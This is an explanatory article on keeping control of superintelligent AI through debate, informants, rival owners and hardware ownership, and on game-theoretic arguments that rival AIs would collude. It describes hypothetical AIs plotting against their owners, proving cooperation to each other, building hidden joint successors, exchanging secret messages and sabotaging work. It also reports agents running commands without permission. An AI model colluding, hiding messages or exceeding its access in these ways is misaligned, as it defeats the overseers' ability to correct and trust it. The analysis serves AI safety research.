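# Playing superhuman AI systems against each other, and whether owning their hardware secures control

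## The two strategies and what each claims

In discussions of artificial intelligence, divide and conquer means keeping several AI systems at odds with one another so that weaker humans stay in charge of them all. Its supporters expect AI to surpass human ability, and they want a way to keep control that does not require every system to be trustworthy. A related argument is that owning the hardware AI runs on secures control, because the owner can switch it off. Critics answer that very capable systems would gain more by cooperating with each other than with their owners, and that legal ownership gives control only if someone can enforce it.

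Both strategies are meant for superintelligent AI, which is far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work, including planning and persuasion. Such a system might be misaligned, that is, pursue aims its developers or owners did not intend. Developers cannot rule this out by inspection, as Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Engineers arrange billions of numbers into a mathematical structure, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts them over some months as it works through trillions of words. The resulting numbers, called weights, determine how the model behaves, but nobody can look at 500 billion of them and work out what behaviour they encode.

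A model's weights are a file that anyone with access can copy, but the model can't do anything without compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power that companies use to train and run AI systems. Many models now work as agents, taking many steps on their own with tools such as a command line or a browser, so a misaligned model could take actions as well as produce text.

Nobody can certify a model's aims from its weights, so the divide-and-conquer strategy is meant to make those aims matter less. An AI can have any aims, as long as it gains more by working against the other AIs than by working with them. Collusion would ruin this arrangement. AI systems collude when they cooperate against the interests of the people who set them to compete with or check each other.

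### Three forms of divide and conquer

Depending on the proposal, the AIs argue in front of a human, inform on each other, or hold each other in check on behalf of rival owners.

The proposal to have AIs debate each other comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). Two agents receive a question or a proposed action and take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human then judges which agent gave the most true and useful information, and the developers train the agents by having them play this game repeatedly. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes the goal as getting safe advice from highly capable AI, including on matters too complicated for the human to judge alone.

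Irving and his co-authors measured that gain with complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much work they take. A judge with limited time who examines a proposed answer can settle the questions in a class called NP, those for which a correct answer comes with a proof that is quick to check. The same judge, listening to two debaters who play perfectly, could settle any question in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and that most computer scientists believe is far larger. Debate makes this possible because it follows only one path through what may be an enormous tree of points and counterpoints. Each debater steers towards the claim where the other is weakest, and the judge has to check only the claim at the end.

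The debaters are scored so that one can gain only if the other loses. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), if *p* is the probability that the judge's procedure decides for the first debater, the first debater's expected payoff is *p* and the second's is 1 − *p*. These payoffs always add up to 1, which makes the debate a constant-sum game, so no deal between the debaters can raise both scores. The paper shows that, where a debate protocol of its kind exists for a question, the side arguing for the correct answer has the larger expected payoff, even if it can use only a fixed amount of computing time.

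For this to work in practice, the human must be able to check the last claim correctly, and training must find the honest strategy that the proof shows exists. The debaters must also care only about the score, which is the condition most easily broken. If both AIs want something after the debate ends, such as less supervision, they share an interest that the score doesn't capture, and the game as a whole is no longer constant-sum.

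An informant is an AI that reports another AI's plot to humans instead of joining it. Humans hope these reports will reveal schemes too subtle for people to notice on their own. Kraus suggests a modest version in which cheap, fast language models search a stronger system's memories, outputs and emails for signs of malice. In more ambitious versions, equally capable AIs watch each other and get a reward for reporting a plot.

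The difficulty with this strategy is finding a suitable informant. It has to be clever enough to detect the tricks of the system it watches, yet either too weak or too well-intentioned to need watching itself. If it could join the plot, it also has to value the humans' reward more than its share of the plot's gains, given the chance that the plot fails. So the humans must have something the AI wants and cannot take. They must also know how to act on a report, since developers can shut down a misaligned model without learning how to train a better one.

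In the third arrangement, companies or states each run their own AI, without needing a human judge or a reward. The hope is that if any owner or AI tried to seize power, the others would stop it. Kraus argues in its favour that by the time a superintelligence appeared, it might face billions of competent AI agents as well as billions of people, many of whom would not want any single agent to take over.

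Playing AIs against each other works only if they stay roughly level and each takes its owner's side. If one pulled far ahead, the others could not check it. Yudkowsky and Soares think it "a hard call" whether that would happen. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page in the online resources for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they consider a single AI that uses a breakthrough to dominate its competitors, and also several AIs that avoid a wasteful contest by building one successor to represent them all. If the AIs did not take their owners' side, they could keep a stable balance of power among themselves that left the owners out.

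### The ownership claim

People who say that the owner will have the final say over a machine may be thinking of any of three kinds of control. Title is legal ownership, which courts and police enforce. A woman whose car has been stolen still has title to it. Physical possession means being able to reach the machines and cut their power. A house guest who can reach the fuse box has this kind of control over the lights without owning the house. Administrator access means holding the software permissions that determine what a computer or cluster runs. The IT department usually keeps this access on office laptops, so an employee who takes a laptop home every evening still cannot install a game on it.

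The claim that owning the hardware secures control is strongest when the owner can sell the machines, reassign them to other work or switch them off, and can call on the courts and the police if anyone interferes. An AI can do nothing without compute, and the compute sits in buildings that belong to companies or states. The AI has no legal title to the machines and needs the owner's consent to keep running, while the owner can wait. On this view, the owner doesn't have to be cleverer than the AI to control it, just as a landlord doesn't have to be cleverer than a tenant.

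Elon Musk made a claim of this kind publicly in May 2026, after his company SpaceX had moved its own AI training to a newer data centre, Colossus 2, and leased the older Colossus 1 to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, quotes Musk as writing that SpaceX would "reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if a customer's AI acted in ways that harmed humanity. Willison presumed that Musk himself would decide what counted as harm, and called this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic. Fortune (2026) noted that the press release contained no such clause and found it unclear whether the contract did. By late November, SpaceX was making more than half its money by renting compute to its rivals Anthropic and Google, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*.

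Musk's threat matters because Anthropic is a company that has contracts to protect and must answer to courts. Contracts and courts might not restrain an AI working against its owner, and in July 2026 agents at OpenAI ran commands on the company's research computers without its permission. The leases also complicate the strategy of having rival owners' AIs hold each other in check, because some of the rivals run their models on a competitor's hardware.

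### The main objections

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. They object to divide and conquer in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, another page of the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It*. They compare the strategy to a few children nominally governing a city of sociopaths. The sociopaths start out in warring factions, which suits the children, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this could stay stable for long. The children may even keep a chest of treasure to reward any sociopath who informs on a plot, but it will protect them only until the sociopaths can grab it.

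The chest also illustrates the objection to relying on ownership. It belongs to the children, but that helps them only while somebody will stop a thief. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs might well agree to respect one another's property, but would have no need to extend the agreement to humans who could offer little resistance.

They expect the strain to be worst if people set misaligned AIs to work on alignment itself. In the city, that would be like asking the sociopaths to complete a ritual that makes the children rulers forever and leaves the sociopaths a pittance. Once humanity had a superintelligence on its side, the AIs that helped build it would never get another chance at the resources they wanted, so they would look harder for a way to collude as the work neared completion.

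The city analogy relies on every adult being a sociopath, which amounts to assuming that every capable AI is misaligned. Kraus does not accept this assumption. He thinks that alignment may be easier than Yudkowsky and Soares believe, and that it might not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. If a fair number of the adults were honest, a plotter would take a risk each time he approached a stranger, and some adults would accept the children's reward. The engineer K. Eric Drexler goes further, arguing that developers can arrange many AI systems so that collusion is hard even where they cannot trust each one. The analogy also assumes that the adults could overpower the children whenever they chose. That seems a fair description of a superintelligence that can act freely in the world, but it is much less obviously true of a system that is only somewhat more capable than people and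 still depends on them for electricity.

### The dispute of November 2026

These questions drew wide public attention in November 2026, when the heads of the leading AI companies quarrelled over whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a *New York Times* conference that gradually handing society's future over to AI was a "terrible idea". On 22 November, after an Anthropic employee announced that they had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" (Giella 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*).

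Neither man named Anthropic, but Mills (2026) did three days after Wang's post, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. People familiar with internal discussions told her that some Anthropic employees had come to believe that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Their reasoning resembles the case for self-driving cars: once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational and perhaps unethical. Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, one of the three people who proposed AI debate in 2018. In February he spoke of turning "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.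 Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he opposes letting AI govern society, but distinguished this from letting it carry out a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", as quoted in a follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). Axios stood by its story. The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

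The three men disagree less on the principle than their tone suggests, since all of them say that people should go on governing themselves. But people may be unable to enforce a decision to stay in charge. Wang's post raised this doubt too, since he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people in every field. Divide and conquer and ownership are both attempts to show how a weaker party might keep control. On 30 November, Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman proposed limiting the gap in intelligence instead. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI laboratories to agree on how smart superintelligence may become, and to have safeguards ready before each increase.

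## The theoretical case that rival AIs would side with each other

The kind of limit on intelligence that Altman and Brockman want would keep AI below the level at which humans would need divide and conquer to work. Without such a limit, the strategy depends on superintelligent AIs remaining rivals, and Yudkowsky thinks they would not. He makes this argument in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay that MIRI, the institute he co-founded, hosts in revised form. He imagines humanity alongside twenty superintelligences with different aims, and writes that the "natural and obvious equilibrium" is for the twenty to cooperate with each other and not with humanity.

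He argues that all twenty AIs would do better by cooperating than by betraying each other. The humans want them to betray each other, an outcome that none of the twenty wants. Since the AIs are far better planners than the people who designed the arrangement, they will probably find a way around it that the designers missed.

Yudkowsky does not have to identify that way around in advance, which makes his argument hard to refute and hard to test. Drexler complains that people have dismissed promising safety methods because of the argument, and says that such a sweeping dismissal requires something like a theorem. Yudkowsky does not expect a formal proof. He grants that some conceivable set of twenty superintelligences would include one that betrayed the rest, but he doubts that developers could find such a set with present training methods, or that the betrayal would do humanity much good.

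### Why different aims leave room for a deal

Supporters of divide and conquer often reason that AIs misaligned with humanity will also be misaligned with each other. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to make staples compete for the same metal. But competition alone doesn't put them in a constant-sum game, the way scoring does for two debaters.

Suppose that a paperclip AI and a staple AI each value control of the universe at 1 and everything else at 0, and that their owner may soon switch both off. If either AI takes control, their combined value is 1, but if the owner switches them off, it is 0. The AIs therefore share an interest in getting rid of the owner. Afterwards they could toss a coin for control of the universe, which would give each an expected value of 0.5. Even a 1% chance of control would be better for an AI than being switched off.

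The coin toss would lose its appeal only if each AI hated the other's success as much as it wanted its own. Let an AI's own victory be worth 1 to it, its rival's victory −1, and a shutdown of both 0. The toss is then worth 0 on average, the same as the shutdown, so the AIs have no reason to plot. Yudkowsky accepts that one of two AIs with exactly opposite aims might have an incentive to inform on the other, but he thinks building such a pair would take far more control over an AI's aims than developers have. Some critics reply that reversing an aim is mathematically easy. Developers can easily reverse the sign of a reward during training, but if they could count on the model to adopt the reversed reward as its aim, they would already have solved much of the alignment problem.

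Another objection is that somebody will own the universe in the end, so whatever one party gains, the others must lose. This leaves out the resources that a war would destroy. And even if the total were fixed, two of three parties could still gain together at the expense of the third, which could be either the humans or one of the AIs.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Two AIs work for an owner, and each gets 1 for serving. If they instead plot together, they succeed with probability 0.8 and each gets 50. If the plot fails, each loses 20. An AI that serves also reports any plot it learns of. The plotter then loses 20, and the informant gets a reward, *R*, instead of its usual 1.

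Joint plotting is worth 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 20 = 36 to each AI, so the payoffs to either of them are:

| | The other AI plots | The other AI serves |
|---|---|---|
| **This AI plots** | 36 on average | −20 |
| **This AI serves** | *R* | 1 |

Let *q* be the probability one AI assigns to the other plotting. Plotting is worth 36*q* − 20(1 − *q*), and serving is worth *Rq* + (1 − *q*). If the reward *R* is below 36, plotting is better when *q* is above 21 / (57 − *R*). This threshold is about 0.40 for a reward of 5 and about 0.78 for a reward of 30. If the reward is above 36, serving is always better, even if the AI is certain that the other will plot.

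Mutual service is an equilibrium at every level of reward, meaning that neither AI gains by changing its choice alone. An AI that plots while the other serves gets −20 instead of 1. Below a reward of 36, mutual plotting is also an equilibrium. Both AIs prefer it to mutual service, but each will risk plotting only if it expects the other to plot too. Yudkowsky's argument therefore requires both that the AIs would benefit from cooperating and that each has grounds to expect the other to cooperate.

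By raising the reward above 36, the owner puts the AIs in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by serving, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both plotted than if both served. On the usual analysis, both serve. Much of the theory of how AIs could trust each other concerns ways to escape this dilemma.

The AI also has to believe the owner. Suppose the owner promises 50 to an informant, and the AI expects nothing if the owner breaks its word. Informing will then beat the 36 from plotting with a sure partner only if the AI puts the chance that the owner keeps its word above 0.72. The AI may well doubt the promise, because the owner could take the report and then retrain or delete the informant, which has no court to appeal to. The plotters face a similar problem, since each must trust the other to hand over its half after they win.

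The chance of success matters as much as the reward. If that chance fell from 0.8 to 0.3, joint plotting would be worth 1, no more than honest service. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes an imaginary misaligned system that knows it has no reasonable chance of seizing power over the company that runs it, and expects the company to watch it. Most of the time it does as it is asked, but it subtly sabotages some work that is hard to evaluate. Yudkowsky, by contrast, assumes that his twenty systems are strong enough to win if they act together.

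### Programs that read each other

People in a prisoner's dilemma cannot see each other's intentions, but a computer program can be given another program's text to read. Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) analyzes the consequences. In its example, two programmers each decide whether to open their disk space to public use. Both gain if both open it, but each does best by keeping their own space closed while the other's is open. Each programmer submits a program to make the decision, and each program can read the other.

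Each programmer could submit a program that compares its own text with the other program's, cooperates if they are identical, and defects otherwise. If both submit it, both programs cooperate. If one programmer submits anything else, the second programmer's program defects, and the first does worse than under mutual cooperation. Neither can gain by switching, so cooperation is stable even though the game is played only once and nobody enforces a contract. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium.

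The method would let the two AIs plot even when the owner offers 40 for informing. Each would run a program that plots only if the other AI runs the same program. If one AI changed its program to collect the 40, the other would not plot, so there would be nothing to report.

Tennenholtz also proved a more general result, which is less favourable to Yudkowsky. If an outcome gives every player at least as much as it could secure when all the others try to keep its payoff as low as possible, then some set of programs makes that outcome an equilibrium. In the example with a reward of 40, an AI can always secure 1 by serving, so joint plotting meets this condition, but so does joint service. Reading each other's programs therefore makes a conspiracy possible but not inevitable, and the AIs would still have to settle on the same program beforehand.

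Comparing texts is also fragile. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch points out that a program of this kind will defect against a copy of itself that differs only by an added comment. Two copies of one model running on identical weights could pass the comparison, but two AIs from rival companies never would.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, found a way for programs with different source code to cooperate. Their program, FairBot, cooperates if it can find a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Searching for a proof avoids the endless chain of simulations that would result if each program simulated the other and copied its choice. As long as FairBot's logic proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit it.

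When two FairBots meet, they cooperate, although each is waiting for a proof about the other and mutual defection might seem just as possible. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Suppose a system of logic can prove that if a certain statement has a proof, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself. Let the statement be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". It follows from FairBot's code that a proof of this statement would cause FairBot to cooperate, which would make the statement true. The theorem therefore applies, so the proof exists, and both programs find it and cooperate.

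This still works if the two FairBots are written in different programming languages, and even if they use somewhat different systems of logic. FairBot's weakness is that it also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which it could safely exploit. Barasz and his co-authors therefore built PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and it defects against the program that always cooperates.

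These proofs assume programs with unlimited time to search, but Critch extended the result to programs with limited memory and speed. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives the same equilibrium for agents that examine each other's policies (the rules that map situations to actions) before choosing their actions.

*Proof of Collusion* explains why cooperation by proof is a danger for schemes that set AIs against each other. It doesn't require the AIs to have similar designs or goals, so two debaters with nothing in common could use it to avoid exposing each other's errors. In a comparable example from Yudkowsky, people have an AI that secretly wants paperclips check machine designs by an AI that secretly wants staples. The designer commits to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets its designs through. The designer doesn't need to know what the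 checker wants, but the checker must be able to verify that the commitment is real.

FairBot is a few lines of code with one rule, but nobody knows how to prove from a present-day language model's weights that it will keep a bargain. Yudkowsky himself calls the weights "giant inscrutable matrices". He expects superintelligences to do better, and he also thinks they could coordinate without certainty by reasoning about probable versions of each other's code. In the worked example, a rough estimate is enough when the reward is 30, because an AI needs to be only about 78 per cent sure that its partner won't inform. It isn't enough when the reward is 40, because an AI would do better by informing even if it were certain that its partner wouldn't. In that case, each AI needs evidence that its partner's choice depends on its own.

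An AI must also know that the code it has read is the code its partner is running. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky's essay, raises the possibility that AIs will deceive each other about this. A company with administrator access could also deceive its own AI by presenting it with a false conspirator to test whether it would collude.

A related objection is that nearly every technique for letting AIs trust each other would also help humans to watch them. If one AI can inspect another's weights and find out what it intends, the owner may be able to use the same technique. The owner already has the weights, while a rival company's AI would first have to obtain them. But the objection holds only if people can interpret the results without relying on an AI. If that takes a superintelligence, the owner still needs one AI to report truthfully on another.

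### Joint successors and merged aims

AIs that cannot read each other might still agree to build something that both can read. The programmer Wei Dai proposed this in a mailing-list message, *trade or merge?* (2008). Two companies that want to cooperate can trade, which means haggling and enforcing contracts, or merge, which saves those costs but brings the lasting expense of making employees act in the company's interest. Dai thought merging would suit AIs better than companies. Two AIs could build a third that pursues a weighted average of their aims, then give it all their information and property. If the functions *U*₁ and *U*₂ represent the two AIs' aims by giving each outcome a number, the new AI would maximise *wU*₁ + (1 − *w*)*U*₂, where *w* is the agreed weight.

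This plan is appealing because both AIs can watch the new one being built from the first line of code, whereas an existing AI can hide what it is running. They could build it in a place they both monitor and transfer their resources to it gradually, so that neither is ever at great risk. Once the new AI is in charge, the old ones no longer have to trust each other. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might choose to merge into one.

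The parties would still have to agree on the weight, which is a bargaining problem with no generally accepted solution. Equal weights may not produce equal shares. If a tonne of steel yields more value as paperclips than as staples, an AI that maximises the simple average will turn all the steel into paperclips, and the staple AI will have given up everything and received no staples. A careful negotiator would foresee this and ask for a fixed share of the steel instead, but the parties would then have to agree on the share.

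To create a successor, each AI must also be able to state its own aims precisely and to build a new AI that reliably pursues the aims it is given. Nobody can do either yet, and the second is the alignment problem that human developers face. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* expresses doubt that an explicit function will fully describe an AI's values. Supporters of the idea answer that if two networks could each isolate the part that encodes their values, they could train a successor on the combined output of those parts without writing the values down. Nobody knows whether a network's values sit in a separable part. In the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs might instead redesign themselves so that other AIs could see that they were trustworthy. They argue that this would be worth a lot of effort because of the deals it would make possible.

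The owner could also get in the way, since the AIs would need computers and some privacy to build a successor. In a second version of Yudkowsky's example of the designer and the checker, the humans build it for them. The staple AI hides the code for a new superintelligence inside its machine design, in a form that only a superhuman checker would recognise. The checker sees that the new AI will divide the universe between itself and the staple AI, so it approves the design, and the humans build it. This version doesn't depend on unusual theories of rational choice, but it does depend on people building a complicated design they cannot understand.

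Humans would struggle to join such a project as partners. They could watch the successor being built, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that humans could tell a fair design from one that would cheat them. Dai has since argued that an AI that lets its owner shut it down cannot easily merge with one that accepts no such limit. It would therefore miss the gains from merging and might lose out to AIs that had merged. On this view, competition between AIs would tend to eliminate the ones that people can control.

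All this describes a fully developed ability, but AIs would presumably acquire it gradually. No current model can merge its aims with another's. If the ability grows slowly, people should see clumsy attempts at coordination before successful ones, and they would have some time to respond.

### Reasoning alike

AIs could in principle cooperate without reading or building anything, if each knew that the other thinks as it does. Barasz and his co-authors trace this idea to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s. Two perfectly rational players in the same position will make the same decision, just as two good students given the same sum will get the same answer. Either both will cooperate or both will defect, so each should cooperate if it prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality.

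If superintelligences think in this way, the owner cannot prevent a plot by keeping them apart. Each would infer from its own decision to plot that the others had decided the same, so they could begin without communicating. Supporters add that AIs should become more alike as they improve, because there may be one best decision for a given aim and situation, and better reasoners will come closer to it. Humans would be left out because they cannot predict the AIs well enough to make their own choices depend on what the AIs will do.

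The argument rests on a disputed theory of choice. On the more traditional view, an AI's decision cannot cause the other AI to act differently, so it should inform and take the reward even if the two are very alike. Barasz and his co-authors describe Hofstadter's claim that similar minds are enough as controversial, "to say the least", and they built FairBot partly to get cooperation from a firmer assumption, that each player can read the other's code.

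AIs that reason similarly may also act differently when their situations differ. The designer and the checker in Yudkowsky's example have different aims, information and opportunities, so neither can assume that the other's decision will mirror its own. Copies of a single model come closest to mirroring each other. Because they have the same weights, they tend to produce the same output from the same input, whichever theory of choice is right. A company that sets ten copies of one model to watch each other is therefore relying on much weaker rivalry than one that uses ten models of different origin.

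### The argument from faster communication

A simpler argument for Yudkowsky's conclusion doesn't rely on proofs, successors or unusual theories of choice. Powerful groups that dislike each other often exploit a weaker group together. Oligarchs who fear one another still live off the same population, and senior managers who compete for promotion side with each other against their staff. They can do this without loyalty because they talk to each other more often, and understand each other better, than they do the weaker group. Each meeting is a chance to adjust the bargain, and the weaker group is absent from most of them, so it has few chances to protect its interests.

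Suppose two hostile industrial nations want to colonise a tribe's land. A clever member of the tribe offers to help one nation against the other in return for protection. The offer is good, and the nation considers it seriously. But before its next meeting with the tribe, it meets its rival many times to discuss trade, borders and other matters. Its diplomats hint at the offer to gain an advantage in another dispute, the rival guesses the rest, and the offer loses the surprise that made it valuable. The rival can then make the nation a better offer, which the tribe never hears about.

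The worked example shows how such a counter-offer could succeed. Suppose the owner secretly offers one AI 40 to inform. The other AI finds out and gives up part of its share, so that a successful plot would give the tempted AI 60 and leave 40 for itself. Plotting is now worth 0.8 × 60 − 4 = 44 to the tempted AI, which is more than the owner's 40. The other AI expects 28 and still prefers that to serving for 1. The owner could prevent this by making the same offer to both AIs. The plot is worth only 72 to them together, so no split could give each more than 40. But the owner has to know to do this, and the AIs can revise their terms far more often than the owner can revise its offer.

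This argument requires only that AIs have a way to communicate too quickly or subtly for their supervisors to follow. Existing neural networks are closer to meeting that condition than to proving theorems about each other. Yudkowsky and Soares note in the same resources that separately trained models can already send each other secret messages, and that some models settle on strings that people take for gibberish but other models rate highly.

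However, the argument describes only a tendency. Colonial powers also fought each other over territory, and a tribe's choice of ally could affect how well it fared. An AI's owner also has an important advantage over the tribe, which could not decide when the two nations' diplomats met. The owner can often limit which AIs exchange messages, how much they can write and what they remember afterwards. Drexler's case for keeping AIs apart relies partly on such restrictions.

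### Rival coalitions and temporary alliances

Some critics see no reason why the AIs should all be on one side and the humans on the other, as they are in every argument for collusion so far. Developers are trying to align their models, and even if none fully succeeds, some models will probably care about people to some degree. Those models would have something in common with each other and with humanity, while AIs with unrelated aims would share only a wish to escape control. The partly aligned models may therefore form the more natural coalition.

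Their errors might even cancel out. Suppose two AIs both want to preserve humanity, but one wants to abolish pleasure and the other wants to increase it as far as possible. An obvious compromise is to preserve humanity and leave its pleasures alone, which is better for people than what either AI wanted. The methods of building trust would help this coalition too. AIs that could prove facts about their aims to each other could find the partners whose aims were closest to their own, and a misaligned AI would have trouble pretending to be friendly to humanity.

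Much depends on what partial alignment means. Yudkowsky and those who agree with him doubt that an AI trained by present methods would still care about people once it became superintelligent. Even if some did, a coalition of partly aligned AIs might keep people alive without taking orders from them. The objection therefore gives more hope for human survival than for human control, which is the aim of divide and conquer. It does undermine the idea that twenty superintelligences would automatically form a single bloc. A plotter unsure which of the other nineteen would side with humanity must lower its estimate of *q*, and if the reward on offer is high, a small reduction could deter it.

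Critics also argue that any alliance between misaligned AIs would be temporary. Once humans were out of the way, the strongest AI would turn on its partners, and the partners should foresee this. Suppose the two AIs in the worked example expect to fight after a successful plot, with an even chance of winning. The winner gets the whole 100 and the loser loses 20. Success is then worth 40 on average instead of 50, and joint plotting is worth 28 instead of 36. The owner can deter the plot with a smaller reward, but the AIs still have a strong reason to plot.

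The result changes if one AI is clearly weaker. With only a one in five chance of winning the fight, it would value a successful plot at 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 20 = 4. Joint plotting would then have a slightly negative value for it, so it would rather serve the owner for a payoff of 1. A weak AI has good reason to protect the humans if it expects to be the next victim. The stronger AI could persuade it to plot by offering a guarantee, such as a joint successor that both had inspected, but today's networks lack the abilities this would require.

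Yudkowsky accepts that people might be able to keep relatively weak AIs from cooperating, but he doubts that such AIs could protect the world from stronger ones, which he expects other developers to build within months. Drexler thinks they could, if people used them to design and test defences before the stronger systems arrived.

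## The theoretical case that rivalry can be kept up

People could use weaker AIs to prepare defences against stronger ones only if the weaker AIs did not collude to sabotage the designs for those defences. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes how developers could arrange a group of AIs to make such collusion hard. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), Drexler recalls that around 1990 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish the idea.

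Drexler's argument is about oracles, AIs that answer questions and take no other action. Some oracles propose solutions to a problem, others criticise the proposals, and people act on the proposals that withstand criticism. Drexler assumes that developers can build oracles of superintelligent skill and control what information reaches them. He allows that any oracle may have its own aims and may want to deceive people. The usual objection is that the critics would side with the proposers, so he lists five conditions that affect how easily this could happen, along with their opposites.

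| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
|---|---|
| There are few AIs | There are many AIs |
| A plot can succeed even if some AIs refuse to join | A plot fails unless every AI joins |
| The AIs have similar histories and aims | The AIs have different histories and opposed aims |
| The AIs make repeated decisions that all of them can see | Each AI decides once, and the others cannot see most decisions |
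| All the AIs know these facts, and know that the others know them | The AIs lack shared knowledge of their circumstances |

Drexler thinks that ordinary engineering already favours the right-hand column. A company that wants a good bridge design has reason to ask several different AIs for proposals, so that it can pick the best, and to use several critics, because they will find different faults. A deceptive proposal must get past all the critics, and one honest critic may be enough to expose it. Proposers and critics have different jobs, so the company will naturally train them towards different and often opposed objectives.

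The fourth condition matters because two players who meet repeatedly can keep a bargain without a contract. Each can see when the other breaks it and retaliate the next time. Players who meet only once, or cannot see each other's moves, cannot make this threat. Developers commonly run a model with fixed weights, and unless they give it a memory, it carries nothing over from one problem to the next. An oracle run this way cannot let a bad design through in return for a later favour.

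The lack of a future does not rule out Tennenholtz's one-off bargains, in which each program reads the other's code before acting, but the fifth condition does more to prevent them. An oracle given only a bridge's specification has no information about which AI will review its design, what code the reviewer runs, or whether the question is a test. Developers tend to leave these facts out anyway, because they don't help design the bridge.

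When Drexler restated the argument in 2022, he added free communication as a sixth condition that helps AIs collude. The alternative is to let messages pass only through a few limited channels. Engineers have a practical reason to build systems this way, since a component with fewer connections is less likely to break when another one changes. Drexler also noted that AIs don't need access to a shared clock, and that without one they would find it harder to time a joint move.

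In the restatement, Drexler says explicitly that he is arguing against the claim that every group of superintelligent AIs would collude. One group that would not collude is enough to refute that claim, even if critics can describe a similar group that would. The logic is sound, but it gives limited help to a developer, who needs to know whether the particular group it is about to use will collude.

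Drexler also considers a worst case, in which an isolated superintelligence infers from very little evidence that others like it exist and will choose to plot. He replies that an AI so good at inference would also work out that some of the others have different knowledge and work as judges or competitors, and would conclude that a plot was risky. But this is reassuring only if those different AIs would refuse to join. If they would join, the first AI would presumably work that out too.

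### Useful systems without lasting aims

An oracle has a reason to collude only if it wants something beyond giving its answer. Drexler thinks many useful systems need not want anything more. He starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The thesis allows a superintelligence to have a small goal just as much as a terrible one, though people often cite it as a warning about terrible goals.

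Bostrom also argued that a wide range of goals would lead an AI to protect itself and gather resources, since these help with almost anything. Drexler replies that this applies to goals without a limit in scope or time. A translation system's goal ends once it has translated the sentence it was given, however intelligent the system is. Planning to gain power would only waste computation, and training the system hard for its task would tend to remove such planning.

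Minsky thought of a case that seems to count against this. A machine whose only goal was to play the best possible game of chess might convert every resource it could reach into chess-playing machinery. Drexler answers that practical tasks come with budgets and deadlines. A machine that must move within three minutes has no use for a factory that will take a year to build. This is persuasive if the machine's goal is the limited task its developers intended, but the developers cannot confirm that goal from the machine's weights.

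Drexler has extended the idea from single answers to whole projects. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* describes an "agency architecture" in which some AIs compete to propose plans. People choose among the plans with advice from other AIs, which compete to find problems in them. Specialised agents carry out the steps on a budget and a schedule, while separate systems monitor the work and report to people. Large organisations already divide their work in much the same way.

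Some critics doubt that this can work for the hardest problems, because they expect that either the separate AIs will be too narrow to do the important thinking or one of them will be capable enough to pose the whole alignment problem by itself. Drexler replies that he is dividing roles and not competence, so a very capable model could fill any of the roles, and the difficulty of colluding is supposed to provide the protection.

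Commercial demand may be a more serious obstacle. An agent that spends a week writing software has to remember what it did earlier in the week, and often has to see the work of other agents. Such agents make repeated decisions that the others can observe, which is one of the conditions that help collusion. A company could use oracles without memory for its most dangerous questions and ordinary agents for everything else, but the oracles' work would be slower or clumsier.

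### How the odds depend on independence

Drexler does not quantify how much safety improves with the number of AIs, but an invented example shows that it depends on whether they decide independently. Suppose one informant is enough to expose a plot, and each AI has a 5% chance of informing. The chance that all *n* AIs stay silent is 0.95ⁿ if they decide independently, but 95% regardless of *n* if they all make the same decision.

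| Number of AIs | Chance of silence if each decides independently | Chance of silence if all decide alike |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 95% |

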